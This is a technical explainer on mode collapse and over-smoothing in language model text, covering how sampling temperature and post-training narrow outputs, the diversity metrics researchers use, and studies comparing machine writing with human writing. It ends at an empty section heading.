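# Mode collapse in language model outputs: how it is measured and whether sampling or training changes reduce it

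## What mode collapse and over-smoothing mean

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. Companies train these models further into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which often give nearly the same answer to the same request each time. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on this problem, gives the example of asking for a joke about coffee five times and getting the same pun each time, about a coffee that went to the police because it got mugged. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its default settings, to name a random city in the world. The vast majority of the answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without the user's chat history.

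Mode collapse occurs when a model puts far more probability on a few outputs than the target distribution does, so its samples repeat or resemble one another. The target distribution is the spread of answers that the task calls for. For a random city, that might be an even spread over the world's cities; for a short story, it might be something like the range of stories that people write. Over-smoothed text varies less than comparable human writing in surface statistics such as sentence length and word choice. A model can have either fault without the other, though critics of machine prose often treat them as the same problem.

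### From probabilities to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a context (the user's request plus the text generated so far), the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

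The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences at each step become large by the end. A particular 50-token answer appears in about 0.5% of samples if each token has probability 0.9 given the tokens before it, and in about 60% if each has probability 0.99.

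Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token distribution before a token is drawn. The software divides every token's score by the temperature T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose three possible answers, each one token long, have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the power is 2, so the probabilities are squared to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then rescaled to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. At temperature 2, the power is one half, and the rescaled square roots are 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. The most likely answer therefore becomes more probable at low temperature and less probable at high temperature, but the ranking never changes. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1.

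Changing the temperature has less effect when the distribution is already very sharp. If the three answers start with probabilities of 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004, doubling the temperature still leaves the most likely answer with about 0.88. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on gwern.net, overstates this effect when it calls the setting useless after post-training, saying that the output looks the same at every temperature.

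### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Training begins with the base model, which learns only to predict text. At each position in a very large body of writing, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. If half of all passages of some kind continue one way and half continue another, the best prediction gives each continuation a probability of 0.5. At this stage, therefore, the training objective favors keeping the variety of the source text.

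Everything after the base model is post-training, and it usually has three steps:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers collect example answers and continue training on them with the same next-token loss. The model now imitates a much narrower body of text.
- **Preference training.** People, or models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model on the judged pairs themselves, with no separate reward model.
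- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training raises the probability of the ones that did well. The scorer can be a reward model, in which case this step overlaps with RLHF, or an automatic check such as whether a computer program passes its tests.

Developers commonly add a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning objective, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model (often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning). Apart from this penalty, the usual objective doesn't directly reward variety, so a joke that scores well gets the same high score the fifth time the model tells it. Researchers disagree about how much each step contributes to the collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes much of it to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to favor familiar text.

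### Where the term came from

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on image generation. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two competing neural networks. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, introduced the design and warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same output. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution, and a varied collection of photographs has many. Mode collapse, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains, occurs when a generator that should learn a distribution with many modes produces samples from only a few.

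Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) described complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, the generator's images share the same colors or textures, or show one dog from several angles. The tutorial suggested that collapse may happen because, if the discriminator stays fixed, the generator does best by mapping every input to the single image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Training a language model against a fixed reward model has a similar structure, apart from the KL penalty.

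The term "mode collapse" came into use for tuned language models in 2022. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, credits the earliest account to the pseudonymous writer Janus, whose forum post "Mysteries of mode collapse" compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the base model davinci. When prompted for a random number up to 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while the tuned model strongly favored 97. Janus at first attributed the behavior to RLHF, but added a correction after learning that OpenAI had probably trained text-davinci-002 another way.

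The term has since come to be used more broadly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) applies it to work on political opinions, creative writing and code. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) also applies it to linguistic markers and answers to queries. The gwern.net overview uses it for the recognizable "Midjourney look" of generated images and for models that steer every poem toward rhyme.

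Mode collapse means something different for text than for images, because a language model's softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The answers the model neglects are therefore rare rather than missing. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to test how much this matters. The poems were often repetitive for common forms and topics, but novel ones appeared when the sample was large enough, and for especially unusual prompts the variety approached that of human poets. The paper proposes "model laziness" as a better name, though the label explains little. If the varied answers are still in the distribution, a change of prompt or sampling method may be able to recover them.

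### Sameness within a text, across samples and across models

Three separate phenomena now share the name, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the others.

Within-text variance is how much sentences or words vary inside a single text. A paragraph with sentences of 18, 19, 20 and 18 words has the same average sentence length as one with 4, 41, 12 and 18, but it reads very differently. Over-smoothed text has little within-text variance. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, notes that researchers try to capture this variance with perplexity (how surprising each token is) and burstiness (how unevenly words and patterns cluster across a text). Low scores often go with prose that readers recognize as machine-made. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) places the problem in phrasing. In one text it examines, *The Inner Life of an AI*, the phrase "as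 an AI" occurs 110 times, almost always as a transition at the start of a sentence.

Same-prompt diversity is how much one model's answers differ when it receives the same prompt many times. The coffee joke and Valparaíso are examples of low same-prompt diversity, and ordinary requests produce milder ones. In *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), an article from the technology podcast network TWiT, the presenter Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6 in five fresh chats for a short text message canceling dinner with a friend. Three replies used the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two had a different sentence in common. None of the five gave the friend a reason. Five chats are only anecdotal evidence, but larger studies set out to measure the same pattern.

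Cross-model similarity is how closely different models' answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Parikh asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories for one-word answers, making most requests eight times per model. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in longer answers. They collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models, and the 1,250 metaphors formed two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. They call repetition by a single model "intra-model repetition" and similarity between models "inter-model homogeneity", and treat both as mode collapse.

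A model can give the same answer every time and still differ from other models. When Parikh's prompt asked for a cheese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight runs, while the usual answer from other models was cheddar. Conversely, two models could each spread their answers evenly over the same ten cheeses, so that each would look varied alone but identical to the other. Sentence rhythm is independent of both properties. A model could repeat one story in sentences of varied length, or write a different story every time using only 19-word sentences.

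Lexical diversity is the variety of words or word sequences, and semantic diversity is the variety of meanings. Dhingra cites work on stories that differ in vocabulary but share much the same plot elements. Dhingra also points out that variety can move inside a single answer. Current models tend to answer a contested question with one survey of viewpoints and give much the same survey to everyone who asks, so repeated sampling yields little that is new.

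### Two opposite meanings of smoothing

The word "smooth" causes some confusion because it can describe text or a probability distribution. Over-smoothed text is too even, while a smoothed next-token distribution gives a little probability to a very large number of unsuitable tokens, which leads to text that is too wild.

N-gram models are older systems that predict the next word by counting which words followed the previous few in a body of text. Raw counts give zero probability to any sequence missing from that text, so builders of these models add a little probability everywhere, which is smoothing in the probabilistic sense. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) shows that samples from an unsmoothed n-gram model are locally coherent, while samples from one smoothed with a uniform distribution are nonsense. A single stray word puts the smoothed model in a context that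 was absent from its training text, so its next prediction depends only on the smoothing. Truncation rules are meant to undo this effect in modern models by discarding low-ranked tokens before sampling.

The same model can have both faults. Banayeeanzade and colleagues plotted a next-token distribution from the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and found a very sharp head followed by a heavy tail in which valid and invalid tokens were mixed. The sharp head produces repetition, which is hard to fix by raising the temperature because that also makes the invalid tokens in the tail more likely.

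In a hypothetical example of the difficulty, one token has a probability of 90%, nine good alternatives have 1% each, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens have 0.0001% each, or 1% in total.

| Temperature | Top token | Nine good alternatives | 10,000 unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

At temperature 1.5, the good alternatives have doubled their share, but the chance of an unsuitable token has risen from 1% to 43%. At temperature 2, the good alternatives have a smaller share than they did at the start. Real distributions are less tidy, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues saw the same pattern in theirs. As temperature rose, much of the probability that left the head went to invalid tokens rather than to the rare valid ones.

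### Model collapse and looping text

Model collapse develops over several generations of models, each trained on text produced by the one before, whereas a single model can show mode collapse on a single prompt. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 account, in which repeated training on generated data can shrink a model's coverage of the original distribution, and notes later doubts about how severe the effect is in realistic conditions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models degraded when each generation's synthetic data replaced the real data, but avoided collapse when the synthetic data accumulated alongside it. Mode collapse and model collapse are plausibly linked, since a mode-collapsed model produces a narrow range of training data.

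Looping is a fault within a single answer, in which the model keeps repeating a phrase or sentence, sometimes until it reaches the length limit. It is a known risk when the software always picks the most likely token, because each repetition can make the next one more likely. Several looping answers to the same prompt may still differ, with each repeating a different phrase. A mode-collapsed assistant doesn't have to loop at all, and its coffee joke works fine for someone who hasn't heard it before.

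### When concentration is wanted

Sargent also asked GPT-6 for the capital of Australia in five fresh chats and got Canberra every time. Nobody would want more varied answers. The same holds for some uncertain questions. If the evidence makes a claim about 80% likely, answering "probably" in every chat serves a user better than answering "yes" in four chats and "no" in the fifth. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about safety training, which developers intend to homogenize outputs by driving the toxicity of every one toward zero.

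Dhingra sorts tasks by whether a user or society needs consistency or variety from them. Consistency matters for factual questions and safety rules, while variety matters for creative work and for portrayals of people, where a model that always defaults to the majority group leaves everyone else out. Many requests involve both needs. In Dhingra's example, a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain, and the reply should be consistent about drug interactions and dangerous doses but varied in the treatments it offers. Similarly, programs can be written in different ways as long as each returns the correct result. In conversation, different users may benefit from different replies, but each user expects the assistant to stay consistent from one day to the next.

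Concentration is a fault when a request has many good answers and the model returns only a few of them. Such requests are common. Jiang and colleagues filtered a public collection of real chatbot conversations and used GPT-4o to classify the remaining English, single-turn queries. It classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended, a ratio of roughly three to one, though the filter had removed very short and very long queries.

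## How variety in text is measured

Researchers measure variety within one text by counting its words and measuring its sentence lengths, and variety across answers by comparing the answers with one another. Each measure captures some kinds of variety and misses others, and many are also affected by unrelated factors such as text length. One score for a model can therefore rise while another falls, even when both are accurate. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled stories from versions of the open model Olmo 3. Between the base model and the finished reasoning model, a score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for varied meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

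### Sentence length

The usual measure of sentence rhythm starts with the number of words in each sentence. The standard deviation s is the typical distance of those lengths from their mean m, where x is the length of a sentence and n is the number of sentences:

s = √( Σ(x − m)² / n )

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of sentence length divided by the mean, which makes texts with different average sentence lengths comparable. Five sentences of 14, 15, 16, 15 and 15 words have a mean of 15, and their squared distances from it add up to 2. The standard deviation is √(2/5), or 0.63 words, and the coefficient is about 0.04. Five sentences of 3, 28, 9, 25 and 10 words also have a mean of 15, but their squared distances add up to 474, so the standard deviation is 9.7 words and the coefficient is about 0.65. Some software divides the sum of squared distances by n − 1 instead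 of n, the number of sentences. This raises the 0.65 to 0.73, so the choice of formula matters for short passages.

Many writers call this coefficient "burstiness", but the word has other uses. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (Sasse, Barham and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to tokens instead of sentences, using either each token's probability or its rank among the model's candidates. Text from Vicuna, a chat-tuned version of the open model LLaMA, was less bursty than LLaMA's own text by probability (0.58 against 0.86) but more bursty by rank (9.7 against 7.9). A claim that machine text is "less bursty" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the quantity measured.

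The coefficient doesn't depend on the order of the sentences. Arranging those in the varied passage from shortest to longest (3, 9, 10, 25 and 28 words) leaves the score at 0.65. The score changes with where the software ends a sentence. If it splits the 28-word sentence at a semicolon into two of 14, the score falls to 0.54, though the text is the same. Genre also affects the score, since dialogue mixes one-word replies with long speeches and a legal notice doesn't.

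### Word variety within a text

The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text (types) by the total number of words (tokens, which here means whole words). The sentence "the cat saw the dog and the dog ran" has nine words and six types, so its ratio is 0.67.

The ratio of different words to total words falls as a text grows, because every word adds to the total but only a new word adds to the count of different words. Suppose a program draws words at random from a list of 1,000 equally likely ones. On average, 100 draws yield about 95 different words, 1,000 draws yield 632, and 5,000 draws yield 993. The ratio drops from 0.95 to 0.63 to 0.20 although the list never changes. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to research from 1944 on children with communication disorders, whose ratios fell as they spoke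 more.

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) avoids the problem by computing the ratio for every run of, say, 50 consecutive words and averaging the results. It misses any repetition that falls outside the window. Another option is the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), which is roughly the number of words it takes for the ratio to drop to a threshold, usually 0.72:

1. Read from the first word, updating the ratio after each one.
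2. When the ratio falls below 0.72, count one "factor" and start a new ratio at the next word.
3. At the end, count the unfinished stretch as a fraction of a factor, equal to (1 − its ratio) / (1 − 0.72).
4. Divide the total number of words by the number of factors.
5. Do the same from the last word back to the first, and average the two results.

In the sentence about the cat, the ratio is 5/6 after six words and 5/7, or 0.71, after seven, which is below the threshold and completes a factor. The remaining words, "dog ran", have a ratio of 1 and add nothing, so the score is 9/1 = 9. Reading backward also gives 9. A more realistic text of 120 words might have two complete factors and a final stretch with a ratio of 0.86, which counts as half a factor, so its score is 120/2.5 = 48. MTLD is unstable for short texts because they contain so few factors, and the threshold is only a convention.

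Readers notice other aspects of vocabulary besides repetition. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, combined MATTR with five other measures, including evenness (how equally a text uses its different words) and dispersion (how often a word recurs within 20 words). They also counted all inflections of a word, such as "run" and "ran", as one type.

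Another approach measures how hard the words are to predict. A text's surprise score is the average negative logarithm of its tokens' probabilities, the same loss used to train base models. Perplexity is e raised to that average. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely choices each time. Short texts score too high because their opening tokens are hard to predict without context. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found that a story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 per token, equivalent to about 490 equally likely choices. The paper corrected for this by showing the model the writing prompt first.

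### Distinct word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n pools a model's answers to a prompt and divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. The answers "time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. Distinct-n is the type-token ratio applied to sequences, so it also gives longer answers lower scores.

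Liu and colleagues proposed the expectation-adjusted version, EAD, to remove that penalty. With U different n-grams, T n-grams in total and a vocabulary of size V, the formula is:

EAD = U / ( V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ) )

EAD's denominator is the average number of different items in T random draws from V equally likely ones. For the list of 1,000 words, it is 95, 632 and 993 at the three lengths, so EAD stays at about 1. Liu and colleagues compared both scores with crowd workers' ratings of ten dialogue systems, which is a small sample. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for the original score and 0.62 for EAD, but on film subtitles it rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. EAD also assumes that all words are equally likely, which is far from true of real text, and it still fell with length on text from Twitter.

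Another difficulty is that papers define V differently. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses the vocabulary size raised to the power n, while Karouzos and colleagues use the plain vocabulary size for every n. With the first definition, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word sequences. Random draws would almost never repeat one, so the denominator is practically equal to T. The correction then has almost no effect, and EAD is nearly equal to distinct-2.

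### Effective number of options

When a request has short, countable answers, such as the name of a tree, a list of each answer's probability completely describes the model's behavior. Two indices from ecology each reduce such a list to one number. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) applies both to the grammatical constructions in news text, treating each construction as a species.

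Shannon: H = −Σ p ln p

Simpson: D = 1 − Σ p²

The sum Σ p² is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the Simpson index is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The Shannon index H is 1.03. Both indices are easier to interpret when converted to an effective number, the number of equally likely answers that would give the same score. Here the effective number is e^H = 2.8 by Shannon and 1/0.38 = 2.6 by Simpson.

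The Shannon version gives rare answers more weight than the Simpson version does. If one answer has a probability of 90% and ten others have 1% each, the effective number is 1.7 by Shannon and 1.2 by Simpson. An effective number does not show the shape of the distribution, since a value near 2 can come from two equally common answers or from one dominant answer with many rare ones. For this reason, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) also report the share of the most common answer in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*

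Adding up the squared shares of each answer overestimates the collision probability on average, especially when there are few samples, because it pairs each sample with itself. Suppose ten samples contain one answer five times, another three times and a third twice. The squared shares add up to 0.38, which gives an effective number of 2.6. Of the 45 pairs of separate samples, 14 match, which gives a collision probability of 0.31 and an effective number of 3.2.

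Researchers need to compare a model's score with that of the target distribution to decide whether the model has collapsed. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse and a ratio below 1 indicates too much variety. Their fine-tuning experiments produced both. If the target probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model's are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.815/0.38, or 2.1. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the model matches the target, because a model with the target probabilities reversed, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, would also score exactly 1 while favoring the target's least likely answer.

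### Comparing whole answers

Exact matches are of little use for stories, because a model can repeat a plot in different words. Skobelev and colleagues' formula can use a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead. Most measures for longer answers also score how similar the answers are to one another.

Self-BLEU measures how much a model's answers overlap in wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is based on the share of a text's n-grams (sequences of n words) that also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU scores each answer using the model's other answers as references and averages the results, so a high score means low variety. In the two metaphors about time, three of the four words match, as do two of the three two-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares, which is √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71.

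A model can lower its self-BLEU just by rephrasing. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set includes different situations, such as a couple who go for a walk without the dog, while the other rewords the same daily walk. With self-BLEU reversed so that higher means more varied, the reworded set scores higher, 0.59 against 0.49.

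Embedding measures are meant to capture differences in meaning. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists is close to 1 when the model represents the texts as similar. Mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs. For three answers whose pairs have cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. The result depends on the embedding model, and two tight clusters of answers can have the same average as an even spread.

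The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number. The cosines are put in a square table, and every entry is divided by the number of answers. The table's eigenvalues add up to 1 and measure how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The score is e^H, with the eigenvalues in place of probabilities. It ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when the cosine between every two of the n answers is 0. Two answers with a cosine of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38. On the sentences about the dog, the score correctly ranks the varied set (2.69) above the reworded one (1.92).

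The Vendi score can be much lower than the number of different ideas in a set of answers. Answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, which raises their cosine similarity, and Schaeffer and colleagues found typical values of about 0.7 even between answers with different ideas. Sixteen answers with sixteen different ideas would have a Vendi score of only 3.9 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7. Karouzos and colleagues also note that when the Vendi score and mean embedding distance are calculated from the same cosines, agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

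Karouzos and colleagues add a measure of logical variety. A classifier estimates the probability that one answer implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is 1 minus the average difference between the first probability and the second. Answers that imply one another score near 0, and answers that mostly contradict one another score above 1. A high score could mean that the model's answers cover a range of views or that they are inconsistent.

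### Tests against human judgment

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran an early test of whether such measures match what people mean by variety. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt with content as different as possible, then to pick one response and rephrase it five times. Both sets varied in wording, but only the first varied in content. They then checked how well each measure separated the two kinds of set, and had other workers rate the sets for comparison. The table gives rank correlations with the intended level of variety, where 0 means no relationship.

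| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Continuations of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

In a separate test, Tevet and Berant varied the temperature of GPT-2 and another model of that period. Distinct n-gram scores correlated more strongly with temperature (0.76 to 0.91) than human ratings did (0.69 to 0.81). The researchers concluded that temperature mainly changed the wording. The models are very old, but the experiment shows how anyone who reports only n-gram scores can mistake rephrasing for new content.

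Later tests also favored embeddings, but showed that incoherent text can distort measures of variety. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 measures with GPT-4o's ratings of sentence sets, after finding that GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human annotators on about 81% of 70 pairs. For well-formed sets written by GPT-4 Turbo, self-BLEU matched GPT-4o's ratings 74% of the time. For sets of nonsensical or scrambled sentences, that figure fell to 28%, well below chance, while an embedding-based Vendi score matched the ratings about 80% of the time for both kinds of set. Incoherent text can still affect embedding-based measures, since nonsensical sentences had a higher average embedding distance than sensible ones.

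Diversity measures are more dependable for comparing methods than for judging a single set of answers. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared diversity scores from a model judge, embeddings and n-grams. When scores were averaged within each of 60 experimental conditions, the rank correlations between the measures were 0.55 to 0.67. The measures agreed less on individual sets of ten responses.

Human ratings also have faults. In Tevet and Berant's pilot studies, raters gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written, and they struggled with sets of more than ten responses. The researchers therefore had raters score quality separately and told them to ignore it when rating diversity. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same bias may have affected its results. The methods ranked in the same order of diversity under human ratings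 and the automatic measure, but one training method's relative diversity score was lower under human ratings. Readers rated that method's stories only 1.8 out of 5 for quality.

### Choosing a reference

A mean embedding distance of 0.2 can only be judged high or low against a baseline. The most useful baseline is human answers to the same prompt, in the same genre and at the same length. Gude and colleagues gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and compared the resulting opening paragraphs with the published ones. They used only news articles because genre can influence sentence structure more than the individual author does.

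Responses to the same prompt can differ in length. Kendro and colleagues gave 240 people and four ChatGPT models the same essay question, with a minimum of 250 words. The models wrote much longer essays, so they had more opportunity to use different words. A raw count of distinct words partly reflects that extra length, so MATTR's 50-word windows give a fairer comparison. Researchers can also cut every text to the same length, but this discards the endings of longer texts.

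Human answers are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced answers to three prompts but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

When the reference is another model, the number of samples and the sampling settings should match too. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model was 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison even, but it gives a lower estimate of the base model's variety than the recommended temperature would.

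### Counting variety among acceptable answers

Mistakes can raise a diversity score. Suppose a base model answers a math problem ten times, giving four correct solutions by one method and six different errors. Its effective number of answers, computed from Simpson's index, is 4.5. A trained model that gives ten correct solutions, five by each of two methods, has an effective number of 2. The base model scores more than twice as high even though it found one correct method and the trained model found two.

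Quality-filtered diversity counts only acceptable answers, so errors don't add to measured variety. Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance over all 16 answers to a prompt, then over only the correct ones. On a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the drop in variety after post-training remained when only correct answers were counted. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% remained, so most of the apparent loss came from fewer errors. The comparison is imperfect because a weaker model leaves fewer correct answers to compare. On grade-school math problems, the base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right and the trained models about 15. A Vendi score can't exceed the number of answers, so the base model's maximum score was lower.

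Stories and essays have no correct answer to check against, so researchers use human ratings or, more often, another language model as a judge. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that a judge reading one answer at a time can't detect mode collapse, because repetition is visible only when answers are compared.

A judge may also prefer conventional writing, which would penalize a model for becoming more original. In a blind comparison, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model judge gave every model-written story a perfect score for originality and creativity, in conflict with human ratings. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which judges scored predictable text higher than people did. To test whether post-training causes this preference, they used two families of small open models as judges at successive training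 stages. When the judges chose the better of two stories, the estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point in every trained judge, though the data can't rule out growth of about five points for the most unequal pairs.

Story length and presentation order influenced their trained judges more than they influenced the base models. When asked which story was "more creative", one trained judge chose a scrambled version of a story over the original 87% of the time. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), however, found that a model judge's novelty scores aligned with the preferences of both experts and crowd workers. Studies therefore need to check a judge on the particular question and kind of text they use.

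Judges that rate diversity itself need the same checks. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the more diverse of two sets, it picked the second set 87% of the time, so they had it score each set instead. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared a judge with human raters on 18 prompts and describes their scores as highly correlated. The judge and the raters favored the same training method overall, but the scores listed in the paper for individual prompts correlate at only about 0.4. The comparison gives reasonable support for the judge's overall ranking of the two methods, but much weaker support for its ratings on any single prompt.

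## Comparisons of machine writing with human writing

Most studies that compare machine writing with human writing use the same design. Researchers give a model the headline or opening of a human-written text, have it write the rest, and measure both versions in the same way. This keeps topic and genre roughly the same. The newest models named in these studies date from the first half of 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

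### Sentence length

*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2023) compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with paragraphs from six base models: four sizes of LLaMA, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. The 13,371 articles appeared after the models' release, so the models could not have seen them in training. Each model received the headline and the first three words of the paragraph, then wrote up to 200 tokens at a temperature of 0.7. Generation also used top-p sampling, which kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, and a repetition penalty, which lowered the scores of tokens already in the text.

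The models wrote more sentences of medium length than the journalists and far fewer long ones. The paper's sentence counts give these shares:

| Sentence length in tokens | Journalists | Six base models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19% | 16–18% |
| 11–20 | 25% | 33–35% |
| 21–30 | 25% | 29–30% |
| 31–40 | 19% | 13–16% |
| 41 or more | 12% | 4–5% |

Very short sentences were nearly as common in the models' text as in the newspaper, so most of the narrowing in sentence length came from the lack of long sentences. The sampling settings could explain part of it, because a temperature below 1 and a truncation rule both make unusual continuations rarer.

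Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, found narrowing even at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. They asked tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families to recreate about 6.4 million Wikipedia articles, 600,000 news stories and 600,000 threads from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), an online forum for simple explanations. The models received the first 256 words of each Wikipedia article, the first 180 words of each news story, and only the title of each ELI5 thread.

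The models' average sentence length was close to the human average. News sentences averaged 24.6 words in the originals and between 23.9 and 27.7 in the versions by five models. But the models' sentence lengths varied less in all three genres, and the models wrote fewer very long sentences. The effect was weakest in ELI5.

Ju and colleagues also scored whole articles for reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which combines sentence length and syllables per word into a US school grade. For Wikipedia, the standard deviation across articles was 2.7 grades in the originals and 2.1 in Llama 2's versions. For news it fell from 8.2 to 2.1, but the human figure is implausibly high for published news. The researchers did not clean the data before scoring it, so badly formatted web pages probably inflated that figure.

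Text length may also distort the comparison. An article's score is an average over its sentences, so longer articles tend to have scores closer together, and Llama 2's Wikipedia articles were almost twice as long as the originals. Length can't explain the ELI5 result, though, because the models' texts there were much shorter than the human ones and their scores still varied less.

Newer assistants also write far fewer short sentences than journalists do. Gude and colleagues repeated the *New York Times* comparison with articles from February to May 2025 and six tuned models: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GPT-4o. They again used a temperature of 0.7, with slightly different truncation and repetition settings. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 32% of the journalists' sentences but only 1% to 4% of the tuned models'. In the base models' text from 2023, the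 share was 35% to 39%. The average sentence was about 22 tokens long for the journalists, 18 to 19 for the base models and 26 to 30 for the tuned models.

The prompt may have caused some of this change. Base models continue a text, but tuned models need instructions, and Gude and colleagues asked them for "one paragraph of several sentences", suggesting two or three. That request rules out the one-sentence opening and discourages fragments. Fragments made up 12% of the journalists' sentences and 2% of the tuned models'.

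None of these sentence-length figures measures variation within a single text, because all three studies pooled sentences from thousands of texts. Pooled sentence lengths can vary little because they vary little within each text or because the texts have similar average sentence lengths. The *Times* openings in the 2023 sample had only about two sentences each, too few to have much rhythm. The results fit the view that machine prose is over-smoothed, but a direct test would calculate the coefficient of variation of sentence length for each text.

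### Grammar and rhetorical style

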